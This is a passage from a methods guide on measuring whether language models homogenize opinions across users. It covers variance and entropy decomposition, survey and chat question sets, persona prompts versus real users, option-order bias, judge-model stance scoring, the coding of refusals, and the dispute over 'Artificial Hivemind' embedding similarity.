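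Of the committed answers, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over many rarer comparisons. The effective number was still close to 2, which on its own suggests two ideas of similar weight. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the most common idea. It makes sense to do the same for views, and to decide beforehand how to count an answer that lists several positions.

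### Crossed models and a published example

When the same users ask all the same questions, researchers can estimate every part at once with a crossed random-effects model. "Crossed" means that every user meets every question. "Random effects" means that the model treats the questions and users as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each source varies. For question i, user j and draw k, the score is

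yᵢⱼₖ = μ + qᵢ + uⱼ + (qu)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

where μ is the overall average, q is the effect of the question, u is a user's general tendency across all questions, (qu) is that user's departure from the tendency on a particular question, and e is the chance difference between draws. The between-user part of the earlier split is the variance of u plus the variance of (qu).

Separating u from (qu) distinguishes two versions of Model C that have the same entropy split, with 1 bit between users. In the first, the model says yes to the same half of the users on every question. If the researchers have coded all the answers so that yes is the more left-wing view, these users get a consistently left-wing model, and the variance appears in u. In the second, the model says yes to a different half on each question, so no user gets a consistent slant, and the variance appears in (qu).

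Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, fitted a model of this form with words in place of questions and ten language models in place of users. The language models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is, with five draws per rating. On average, 16.9% of the variance came from particular language models departing from the consensus on particular words. To check that this wasn't noise, the researchers refitted the model to artificial data without any such departures, where the estimated share was less than 0.033%.

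Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, show how much repeated draws can change the reading of a result. They wanted to know whether a service should send each request to whichever language model would answer it best. Nine models answered 497 prompts five times each, giving 22,334 usable answers. The researchers scored each answer by how much an average user would be expected to value it, based on its accuracy, style and source, and divided the variance of the scores as follows:

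| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (raises or lowers all models' scores together) | 44% | 37–50% |
| Model (better or worse on all prompts) | 7.4% | 6.1–9.4% |
| Model on a particular prompt | 24% | 18–31% |
| Repeat draws | 25% | 22–28% |

Differences between prompts account for the largest share of the variance, but this share doesn't measure how answers to the same prompt differ. Repeat draws account for about 44% of the variance among answers to the same prompt. If the researchers had collected only one answer from each model, they could not have separated the last two rows, and they might have mistaken the entire combined 49% for real differences in what each model does well.

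Fradkin and colleagues express this as reliability, the share of the apparent model-by-prompt differences that would persist on another draw. It is 0.48 for a single draw and 0.82 for the average of five. These figures don't transfer to opinion, because the scores measure how much people would value an answer rather than which view it takes, and the comparison is between models rather than users. The design can still be applied to opinion. Here, five draws per combination were enough to separate lasting differences from chance variation in the answers.

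More draws reduce only one kind of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the error due to the sample of test items, the wording of prompts and repeat draws. Researchers can reduce each only by averaging over more items, wordings or draws respectively, so a thousand draws on ten questions don't reduce the error from using only ten questions. Nor does more sampling within one set-up show what a different model, temperature or scoring method would have given. The paper recommends reporting results under different settings next to the main estimate.

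### One question at a time

Researchers need to calculate the between-user part within each question before averaging across questions. If a model says yes to city dwellers on five questions and no on five others, and does the reverse for country people, both groups get a yes half the time. Comparing their overall averages would hide the fact that the two groups get opposite answers on every question.

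The split starts with the question rather than the user because homogenization concerns people who ask the same thing. The formulas would work in either order, and the repeat part would be the same. But in this example, starting with the user would assign the whole bit to differences between questions, because knowing only that someone lives in a city doesn't help predict an answer until one knows the question.

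*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates the spread of answers for every combination of model and question, first over ten repeat draws and then separately over 30 versions of the prompt. If refusals leave fewer than two valid answers, the spread over repeat draws is treated as undefined, not zero. Otherwise a model that declined to answer would appear to have a perfectly stable opinion.

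An average over questions can hide as much as a pooled score. One model might give a minority view 11% of the time on every question, for a within-question entropy of 0.5 bits. Another might give each of two views half the time on five questions and a single fixed view on the other five. Both average 0.5 bits, but only the second gives everyone the same view on half the questions. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, the values behind the 16.9% average range from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender.

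Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, make a similar case in ecology. They define alpha, beta and gamma diversity for each community as well as for the whole, and argue that the most useful information comes from the individual communities. For opinion, this means publishing the figures for each question, or at least their range and the share of questions on which almost all the answers agree. A high average could hide the fact that those are the questions on which people disagree most.

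The average also depends on how much each question counts. If all questions count equally, the average describes the chosen set of questions. If each is weighted by how often people ask it, the average describes what users encounter, and a few popular questions may dominate it. Either choice is defensible, but the same weights have to apply to every term, or the parts will not add up to the pooled total.

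## Choosing the questions, the users and the human comparison

The split describes only the answers researchers collect. They first have to decide which questions to ask, what information about each user to give the model, and whose views to compare the answers with. Any of these choices can produce a false finding of homogenization or hide a real effect.

### Questions from surveys

Survey questions already have human answers. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew Research's American Trends Panel, each with thousands of respondents. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to automation. Because the data include every respondent's answers, background and survey weight (a correction for groups that are over- or under-represented), researchers can calculate the spread of views for the whole country or for one group. A subset of 500 highly contentious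 questions is a better starting point for studying homogenization than the full set.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions asked around the world. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper compares the probability a model gives each option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.08% in Russia chose it. These shares show the spread of views within a country but not which groups disagree. Researchers need individual responses to identify those groups, and the World Values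 Survey provides them.

Both sets use multiple-choice questions, which people seldom send to a chatbot. The format also pushes models to choose an answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that models, even those encouraged in training not to take sides, declined to answer as little as 1–2% of the time. OpinionQA is limited to the United States and to English. Durmus and colleagues caution that these surveys were not designed to test language models, so a model's answers may not mean the same thing as a person's.

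### Questions from chats and debates

Open questions are closer to what people ask. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of conversations with language models. They kept English messages about political issues, grouped them by subject and extracted 212 issues, such as the regulation of cryptocurrency. From messages that asked for help with writing, they made 3,916 templates, keeping the users' phrasing and spelling mistakes. They combined every issue with every template in neutral, positive and negative versions, which gave about 2.5 million prompts.

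IssueBench shows how a model writes about an issue when people ask in many different ways. It doesn't show how the model responds when someone asks for an opinion, and it contains no human answers. To compare the models with voters, Röttger and colleagues used data from a political website, which covered only 20 of the 212 issues.

Smaller sets stay closer to direct questions. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses 100 English questions from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Each question allows several reasonable positions, calls for a value judgement and makes sense without further context. One person made the final selection and deliberately included few narrow requests for recommendations. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines Reddit discussions with debates from Kialo, a website that arranges arguments for and against a claim. Debates are useful for checking which positions an answer covers, but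 how often a position appears on a website doesn't show how many people hold it. OP-Bench, the test set in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), has only 60 questions but pairs them with opinions that people wrote in their own words.

### How settled questions create false homogenization

Of the 212 issues in IssueBench, 25 concern crime or hateful ideology, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Hardly anyone would want a model's stance on these to vary, and GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively about them. On 180 of the 212 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's answers took the same stance. Before interpreting this as homogenization, researchers should remove the 25 crime and hate issues and note that the usual stance on 69 of the 180 was neutral or ambivalent.

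Comparing the model with people doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a set has 40 contested questions, on which a model and the public both have a within-question entropy of 0.9 bits. It also has 20 settled factual questions, on which the model is always right and 10% of the public is wrong, so the model's entropy is 0 and the public's is 0.47 bits. Averaged over all 60 questions, the model scores 0.60 bits and the public 0.76. The model looks homogenized even though it has the same entropy as the public on every contested question, because people make mistakes on the factual ones.

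Survey data can show where people disagree. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, use two scores that run from 0 to 1. For unordered options, they divide the entropy by the highest value it could take with that number of options. For ordered scales, they use a measure called dissention:

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| / d)

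Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, xᵢ is the option's position on the scale, μ is the average answer and d is the distance between the ends of the scale. Entropy is the same for the two five-point splits compared earlier, but dissention is 1 for the even split between 1 and 5 and 0.19 for the even split between 4 and 5.

Researchers should use these scores only after removing the questions that evidence has settled. They shouldn't choose questions by looking at the model's answers, because that would partly decide the result in advance. If the human sample is small, it's best to use one half to select questions and compare the model with the other half. Otherwise the selection will favour questions where chance exaggerated the disagreement among people.

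### Representing users

To separate differences between users from chance variation, researchers need an input for each user that they can send to the model more than once. The possible inputs differ in how much they reveal about the user and in which part of the variation researchers can measure with them.

| Input | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question, repeated | Repeat variation for users who reveal nothing | All differences between users |
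| A stated identity | Between-user variation due to that identity | Everything else that distinguishes people |
| A stated opinion | Sycophancy towards that opinion | How often real users reveal such opinions |
| Stored memory or custom instructions | Between-user variation in a personalized product | Which part of the profile made the difference |
| Real conversations | The spread of answers that people encounter | The separate effects of user, question, wording and chance |

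All but the first need repeated draws as well.

A user's opinion can come up gradually, as it might in a real chat. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a script in which a user talks about the coming elections, complains that Madrid is blocking a vote, and finally backs independence for Catalonia. The user then asks whether Catalonia should be independent and presses twice for a straight answer. In a separate step, the user asks the model to place them on a scale from 0 (unionist) to 10 (pro-independence), which checks whether the cue was clear. If the model places the user correctly but gives everyone the same answer, the cue was clear and had no effect, but if it can't place the user, the cue may have been too weak to test anything.

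For custom instructions, researchers can use text that real people wrote. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains text from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who each wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave and a short description of their own values. Researchers could give a model each person's text in turn and ask it every test question. But the participants were all English-speaking online workers, and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

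PRISM also contains 8,011 conversations between these people and 21 models, but the participants chose their own subjects. For example, older people talked more about elections than younger people. If older people got different answers, their age or their choice of subject could be the reason. A few questions did come up repeatedly, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. People still differed in which answers they preferred. Such overlaps are too rare to support a full split. A better use of real conversations is to add the same test question to the end of each one and sample several answers.

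### Why a persona prompt is not a user

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as someone else, such as a 70-year-old farmer, so the model guesses at the farmer's opinion. A real farmer who mentions their age and asks about compulsory voting wants an answer addressed to them. A model could give very different answers when imitating farmers and students, yet give the same answer to real farmers and students. Wu and Bodhwani add that an invented persona isn't equivalent to a sampled respondent, however plausible it seems, and that generating many personas doesn't show how common each one is.

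Demographic labels also leave out much of what distinguishes people. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) used OpinionQA to compare pairs of respondents who shared all their recorded demographic traits. Their agreement clustered around 0.4 to 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even among pairs who gave matching answers to about 70% of questions, roughly 80% had different political ideologies.

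Hwang and colleagues then had a GPT-3 model predict individual respondents' answers. It was right 43% of the time with no information about the person and 47% of the time with their demographics and ideology. Adding eight of the person's most relevant earlier opinions raised this to 54%. Twenty test users who differ only in demographic labels therefore show how a model responds to those labels, but real users' opinions, histories and phrasing could move its answers further.

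### Choosing the human comparison group

The right comparison group depends on the claim. A population survey suits claims about public opinion, as long as it covers the population in question. Experts suit questions that need specialist judgement, such as the immigration analysis on which 73 research teams reached very different estimates, but experts are few and someone has to decide who qualifies. A person who ticks one box can't be compared fairly with a model that is free to describe several positions, so for essays and other long answers, the best comparison is with people who do the same writing task without a model, like the solo writers in Padmakumar and He's experiment.

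Human figures are also estimates. If 50% of 1,000 randomly sampled respondents favour compulsory voting, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 50 respondents from one subgroup, it is about 14 points, and survey weights usually widen it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of respondents for every subgroup figure and accounting for this uncertainty when comparing the figures with the model's.

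Small samples also make people look more uniform than they are, because they often miss rarer views. If there are k views and all are fairly common, the entropy estimated from n independent answers is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits on average. With five views, the shortfall is 0.14 bits for 20 human essays but only 0.01 bits for 200 model answers, so comparing the two raw figures would hide some homogenization. The simplest remedy is to compare equal numbers of answers.

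People also don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 participants answered the same questions two weeks apart. They repeated their answer on 80% of items from the US General Social Survey and 58% of items from a personality test. Language-model simulations of the same people, also run twice, gave the same answer on about 95% of the survey items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar gap in test–retest reliability, which was 0.78 when pooled across published studies of people and 0.93 for GPT-5.4 answering as synthetic respondents.

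Part of the variation in any one-off survey therefore comes from people answering inconsistently. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and 20% would change their answer if asked again. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.10 is inconsistency and 0.15 is stable disagreement between people. A one-off survey is a fair comparison for a model's total within-question variation, which also includes chance. To compare only the between-user part, researchers need to ask at least some of the people twice.

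AI use by the human participants is a newer problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded when they copied and pasted text. From pasting patterns and participants' own admissions, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants recruited through Prolific and 83.7% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of these groups had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. The suspected AI answers were more alike than the rest, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535 against 0.347.

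Such contamination can hide homogenization by making the human answers look less varied. Suppose people split evenly on a question, but all the AI-written answers take the same side. If 8% of the answers are AI-written, the measured entropy falls only from 1 bit to 0.995. If 83.7% are, it falls to 0.41 bits, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same view could look as varied as people.

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants about AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29.4% of the responses collected with the block were useless, such as one-word replies to open questions. Screening may also get harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors catch simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that complete the whole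 survey as an invented person. Surveys from before chatbots avoid the problem, but opinions may have changed since.

### A worked design

A study with 60 yes-or-no questions, 20 users picked at random from a larger collection of profiles, and 10 draws for each question-user pair would produce 12,000 answers.

Suppose the answers to one question are evenly split overall, but half the users get a yes 66% of the time and the other half 34% of the time. A standard test on that question alone would detect the difference about four times in five, and would often miss smaller ones. Averaging over 60 questions cuts the noise to about an eighth, so the full design could detect an average difference as small as 56% against 44%, though it couldn't reliably identify which questions were responsible.

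Cutting the draws from ten to five halves the cost, but the smallest difference the test would usually detect on one question grows to about 72% against 28%. With one draw per user, the design can still measure the total within-question variation but can't separate differences between users from chance.

Cutting users does a different kind of damage. With U users and R draws each, the sampling variance of the model's overall share of yes answers to a question is

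between-user variance / U + repeat variance / (U × R)

More draws per user shrink only the second term. In the earlier example, where two groups of users get a yes 80% and 20% of the time, the between-user variance is 0.09 and the repeat variance is 0.16. Twenty users with ten draws each give a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Increasing to 100 draws each reduces it only to 6.8 points. Using 40 users with five draws each keeps the total at 200 answers and reduces it to 5.5 points.

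The between-user variance is hard to estimate from a few users. If some users get a consistent slant on every question, adding questions or draws won't make up for a shortage of users. If these slants are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate with 20 users, and from about 0.4 to 8 times with five.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates both points with simulated data on language models that rate texts. The estimated variance between three models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Running one prompt on one model five times raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

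Using fewer questions makes it harder to generalize to questions outside the set. If the between-user variance has a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions, the standard error of its average over questions is at least 0.006 with 60 questions and 0.009 with 30, however many draws there are.

With a single wording, the results would also depend on that wording. Five wordings with two draws each keep the total at 12,000, as long as every user gets the same five. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent, because a paraphrase that adds a new consideration is a different question.

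All these calculations need rough estimates of the variances, which a pilot study can supply. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses pilot estimates to project how much error different combinations of items, prompt versions and repeats would produce within a fixed budget. It presents these projections only as a guide, since they depend on the prompts in the pilot.

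### What to fix in advance

Many of these choices have more than one defensible answer, so a researcher who has already seen the results could pick the combination that gives the most striking one. Before collecting the main data, researchers should write down:

- the rule for calling a question contested, and the weight of each question;
- the exact text of every user cue and question wording;
- the model version, temperature and system prompt;
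- the categories of view, and how to count refusals and answers that list several positions;
- the main measure, its correction for small samples and the method for calculating intervals;
- the human comparison group, the rules for excluding AI-written answers, and whether to compare total variation or only stable disagreement;
- the smallest gap from the human group that would count as homogenization.

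Researchers also need to decide whether the users represent a wider population or only themselves. In Kishore's simulation, the reliability of one design rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the analysis treated the three models as the only ones of interest. The higher figure is legitimate, but only for claims about those three models. Likewise, results from 20 hand-picked user profiles support claims only about those 20 profiles.

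The order of collection matters as well, because companies update their models without notice. If researchers collect one user's answers on Monday and another's on Friday, an update in between will look like a difference between the users. Sending all the prompts in random order prevents this.

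## Turning answers into data on views

Calculating entropy or variance requires a category or a number for each answer, but a model usually answers a contested question in several paragraphs. Researchers can give the model fixed options, or let it write freely and then classify its answers. Every method produces errors, and some of them look exactly like homogenization or variety.

### Option probabilities and forced choice

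The method that takes the least compute, which Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA, works without the model writing an answer. The researcher lists the options as A, B and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and records the probability of each letter as the next token. The researcher then divides these probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. One query gives a distribution that sampling answers repeatedly could only approximate.

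*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) shows that the letters labelling the answers can determine the result. In its illustration, a model answers whether someone has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. When the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, "yes" gets 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, because the model favours A both times.

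A researcher who used only the first order would report a strong lean towards yes and an entropy of 0.52 bits. Averaging the two orders gives 52% yes and an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, as if the model regularly expressed both answers, but 0.42 bits of that entropy come from the order of the options. The model's views can therefore look too uniform if only one order is used, or too varied if the two are averaged. Researchers can check for this by calculating the shares separately for each order and seeing whether the favoured answer stays the same.

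Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, and every model showed a substantial bias toward answers labeled A. Averaged over random answer orders, the responses of models without post-training were nearly uniform on every question, whether Americans' answers were evenly split or lopsided. Models with post-training varied more between questions, but their responses were still closer to uniform than to those of any US state's population. GPT-4 was the most humanlike, yet its responses were closer to the census than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

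These results also cast doubt on the finding that models represent some groups better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the opinion surveys and found that models seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 and the widowed, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital-status groups. The study covers models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the size of the bias it measured may not apply to newer models, but they still need the same check.

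Rescaling also discards any probability that the model gave to something other than an option. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unsampled Truth* that this share was 10–15% for most of the 13 small models they tested, and over 30% for two. If a model put 98% of its probability on refusing, rescaling would make it appear to have a full set of opinions based on the other 2%. Schwager and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer it goes on to write. Researchers should therefore report the discarded share and compare the probabilities with a sample of complete answers.

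In forced choice, the researcher instead tells the model to reply with one option and nothing else, repeats the question many times, and counts the written replies. This works with products that don't show probabilities. It typically errs by creating a position that the model would not otherwise take. A model that normally sets out both sides has to pick one, and a slight lean can produce nearly unanimous replies. The test in which two models were told to name a midterm candidate without hedging had this weakness. Asking the same questions without the restriction shows how often the model takes a side when it doesn't have to, and whether it is the same side.

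### Separating the view from the format

Other parts of a prompt besides the letters can also change an answer. Schwager and colleagues gave models five persona prompts and two personality questionnaires. For each persona, they wrote five equivalent versions of each of four components: the description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. The combinations gave 3,125 prompts per item. Only the persona should have affected the answers, so they treated any effect of the four components as an artefact of the prompt.

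On the Big Five personality questionnaire, switching between equivalent prompts shifted the distribution of answers by about half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the item. Even in models with 14 billion parameters, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more variation than the persona did on some items.

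These figures don't carry over to a large commercial model's answers about voting, because the models were small and the items were about personality. The same design can still be used there, with user cues in place of the personas, to measure how much of the variation is between users and how much comes from each element of the format. A format effect of zero isn't always reassuring, though. The smallest Llama model's answers hardly differed after some format changes, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process that part of the prompt.

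*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* makes a similar comparison for ten value questions from international surveys and twelve models. For each model and question, it calculates

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeat draws + spread over prompt wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations. In those cases, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models, so a single answer would say little about how one model's view differed from another's. Merely changing the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, a distance comparable to that between some countries.

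Repeat draws alone can make a model's opinion look stable even when it changes with the wording of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers in all ten repeat draws on each question because the researchers ran it on deterministic settings. When they reworded the prompt for a question on whether homosexuality is justifiable, its answer changed in 25 of 29 versions.

In a study of homogenization, a high ratio could reflect agreement between models rather than poor measurement, because the ratio's denominator is the spread between models. If twelve models nearly agree on a question, the ratio can be high even though each model answers consistently. Reporting the three spreads separately avoids this confusion.

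### Stance scores from a judge model

When a model answers in free text, another model can score the stance of each answer. The researcher defines a scale, such as −2 (firmly against compulsory voting) to +2 (firmly in favour), and gives the judge model the question and the answer. The judge's prompt shouldn't identify the model that wrote the answer or the user who received it. This method suits the way people use chatbots and scales to thousands of answers.

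A judge's mistakes add false variation. Suppose every answer from a model supports compulsory voting, but the judge labels 5% of them as opposed. The measured entropy is then 0.29 bits, when the true value is zero. The mistakes look like repeat variation if they are random, and like between-user variation if the judge mislabels answers to some users more often than others, perhaps because those answers are longer or more polite. A judge that puts every hedged answer in one category hides real differences.

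To measure these mistakes, people need to label a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge correctly identifies a share *s* of the answers in favour and a share *t* of the answers against, a standard correction gives

true share in favour = (observed share + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example, both *s* and *t* are 0.95 and the observed share is 0.95, so the corrected share is 1. If accuracy differs between groups of users, each group needs its own correction.

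Judge models can do well when they have a clear definition of what counts as different. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether two answers differed in a meaningful way. They gave three judge models a definition of difference for each type of task. For advice and opinions, answers counted as different if they offered different views or perspectives. On all 15 pairs of that type, every judge model agreed with the majority of the human raters. Embedding distance correlated with the human majority at 0.79, and a measure of vocabulary at 0.69.

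That result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Fifteen correct judgements out of fifteen are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%, and one model, GPT-4o, wrote all the answers. The task was also easier than placing an answer on a scale. Schaeffer and colleagues cite research showing that judge models prefer text resembling their own, and that ratings vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. A second judge from another developer helps reveal such biases, but both judges can make the same mistake, so the human labels are still needed.

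### Refusals and answers that give both sides

Many answers to contested questions take no side. A common shortcut is to score them at the midpoint of the scale, which treats "I can't discuss that" and a summary of both sides as moderate opinions.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers on compulsory voting: 30 in favour, 10 against, 40 that set out both sides without choosing, and 20 refusals. An answer in favour scores +1 and an answer against scores −1. In a survey of the public, 75% are in favour and 25% against, which gives an average of 0.50 and a variance of 0.75.

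| How the researcher codes the model's answers | Answers counted | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-sides answers and refusals at 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Both-sides answers at 0, refusals left out | 80 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Only answers that take a side | 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Coding answers that take no position at the midpoint of the scale makes the model look more moderate than the public and less than half as varied. Yet the answers that take a side split exactly as the public does. Counting only those answers shows this match but leaves out the 60% of answers that took no position.

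The solution is to keep all four categories and report their shares (here 30, 10, 40 and 20) before calculating anything else. Researchers can then compare the split among answers that take a side with the human figures. They also need to record which positions each both-sides answer covers, because under Overton pluralism these are the answers a model should give. Refusals are different because they give the user no views at all. The same rules have to apply to people, so ticking "neither agree nor disagree" counts as an answer but skipping the question does not.

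Midpoint coding can also distort differences between users. If a model always says yes to one group and always refuses another, midpoint coding makes the second group appear to receive a moderate view. Leaving out the refusals removes that group from the data, so the difference between the groups disappears. Comparing refusal rates across users before scoring stances reveals the problem.

Refusals are rarely spread evenly across questions. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 versions of the prompt. Dropping such questions removes some of the most contested ones. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused a question on national pride. Only as an illustration, the researchers coded that missing answer as the midpoint, which placed the model on the cultural map near countries in East Asia and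 Eastern Europe, with none from the Middle East or North Africa nearby. They warn against this coding because it creates artificial stability.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can backfire too. The researchers at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's original question about how important God is. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording reduced the ratio to 0.95 and made the refusals visible again.

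### Extracting single claims

A stance score discards the reasons an answer gives. One answer might favour compulsory voting because it raises turnout, and another because voting is a civic duty. To keep these reasons, a researcher can extract the individual claims from each answer, group those that mean the same thing, and compare the groups with those found in human writing.

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) treated each sentence of a book review as one claim. For each book, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by their embeddings. They then assigned the sentences of model-written reviews, and of 500 other human reviews, to the same groups. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot could have written them.

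They calculated two scores. Coverage is the share of the human groups that appear at least once in the model's reviews. It corresponds to Overton pluralism across the whole set of reviews rather than within one answer. The other score compares how often each group appears, which corresponds to distributional pluralism. Some combinations of model and prompt came close to full coverage, but the less common human perspectives still appeared too rarely. Coverage alone would not have shown this, because it counts a group that appears once in a hundred reviews the same as one that appears fifty times.

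The typical error is in how sentences are grouped into claims. A sentence praising a book's ending and one condemning it could be grouped together because they share a subject, which would hide the disagreement. The method of Majer and colleagues also leaves out sentences that fit no group, so a claim that only models make may never be counted. People should read samples from each group to check that the sentences make the same claim and express the same position on it, and samples of the discarded sentences to look for missed claims. Even an accurate list of claims doesn't show an answer's overall verdict, because both supporters and opponents of compulsory voting may say that it raises turnout.

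### Embedding distance and the "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Researchers can also use embeddings to compare whole answers, without categories or a judge. The usual score, cosine similarity, is close to 1 when the embeddings of two texts point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Averaging this score over all pairs of answers to a question measures how similar the answers are. The best-known claim that language models are homogeneous relies largely on this score.

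In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chats and collected 50 answers to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues called the overall pattern an Artificial Hivemind and found the agreement between models more worrying than the repetition within each one.

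Schaeffer and colleagues objected that this comparison set far too low a baseline. Two random answers nearly always respond to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two answers to the same request will be more similar than that if they stay on topic. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different requests.

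They then compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. When they identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. When they had Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each answer to 15 requests, the median was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

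Part of the effect remained under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. The stricter baseline may be too high, because it comes from model answers and would include any style that models share when writing on the same subject. If so, comparing against it understates how much more alike models are than people.

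Another of the original measurements has no clear baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the figure would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and 1 if answers clustered entirely by model, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 independent writers.

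The two sides also disagree about the metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues originally described two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original project's answers, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the correction makes these answers look more concentrated. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. In their current text, Jiang and colleagues refer to two "visually prominent regions" in the caption to the plot of these answers, but still describe "two primary visual clusters" in the body. They also now say that the random-pair figure is "not a matched baseline".

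Neither side had human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts but suspected that AI had written most of them. A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied a human comparison for other prompts. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages. Each prompt already had about three answers from volunteers, and the researchers collected 50 more from each of 23 open-weight models. All the figures below use the same embedding model, though the prompts differ.

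| Pairs of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.657 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas from models | 0.70–0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.750 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | 0.857 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |

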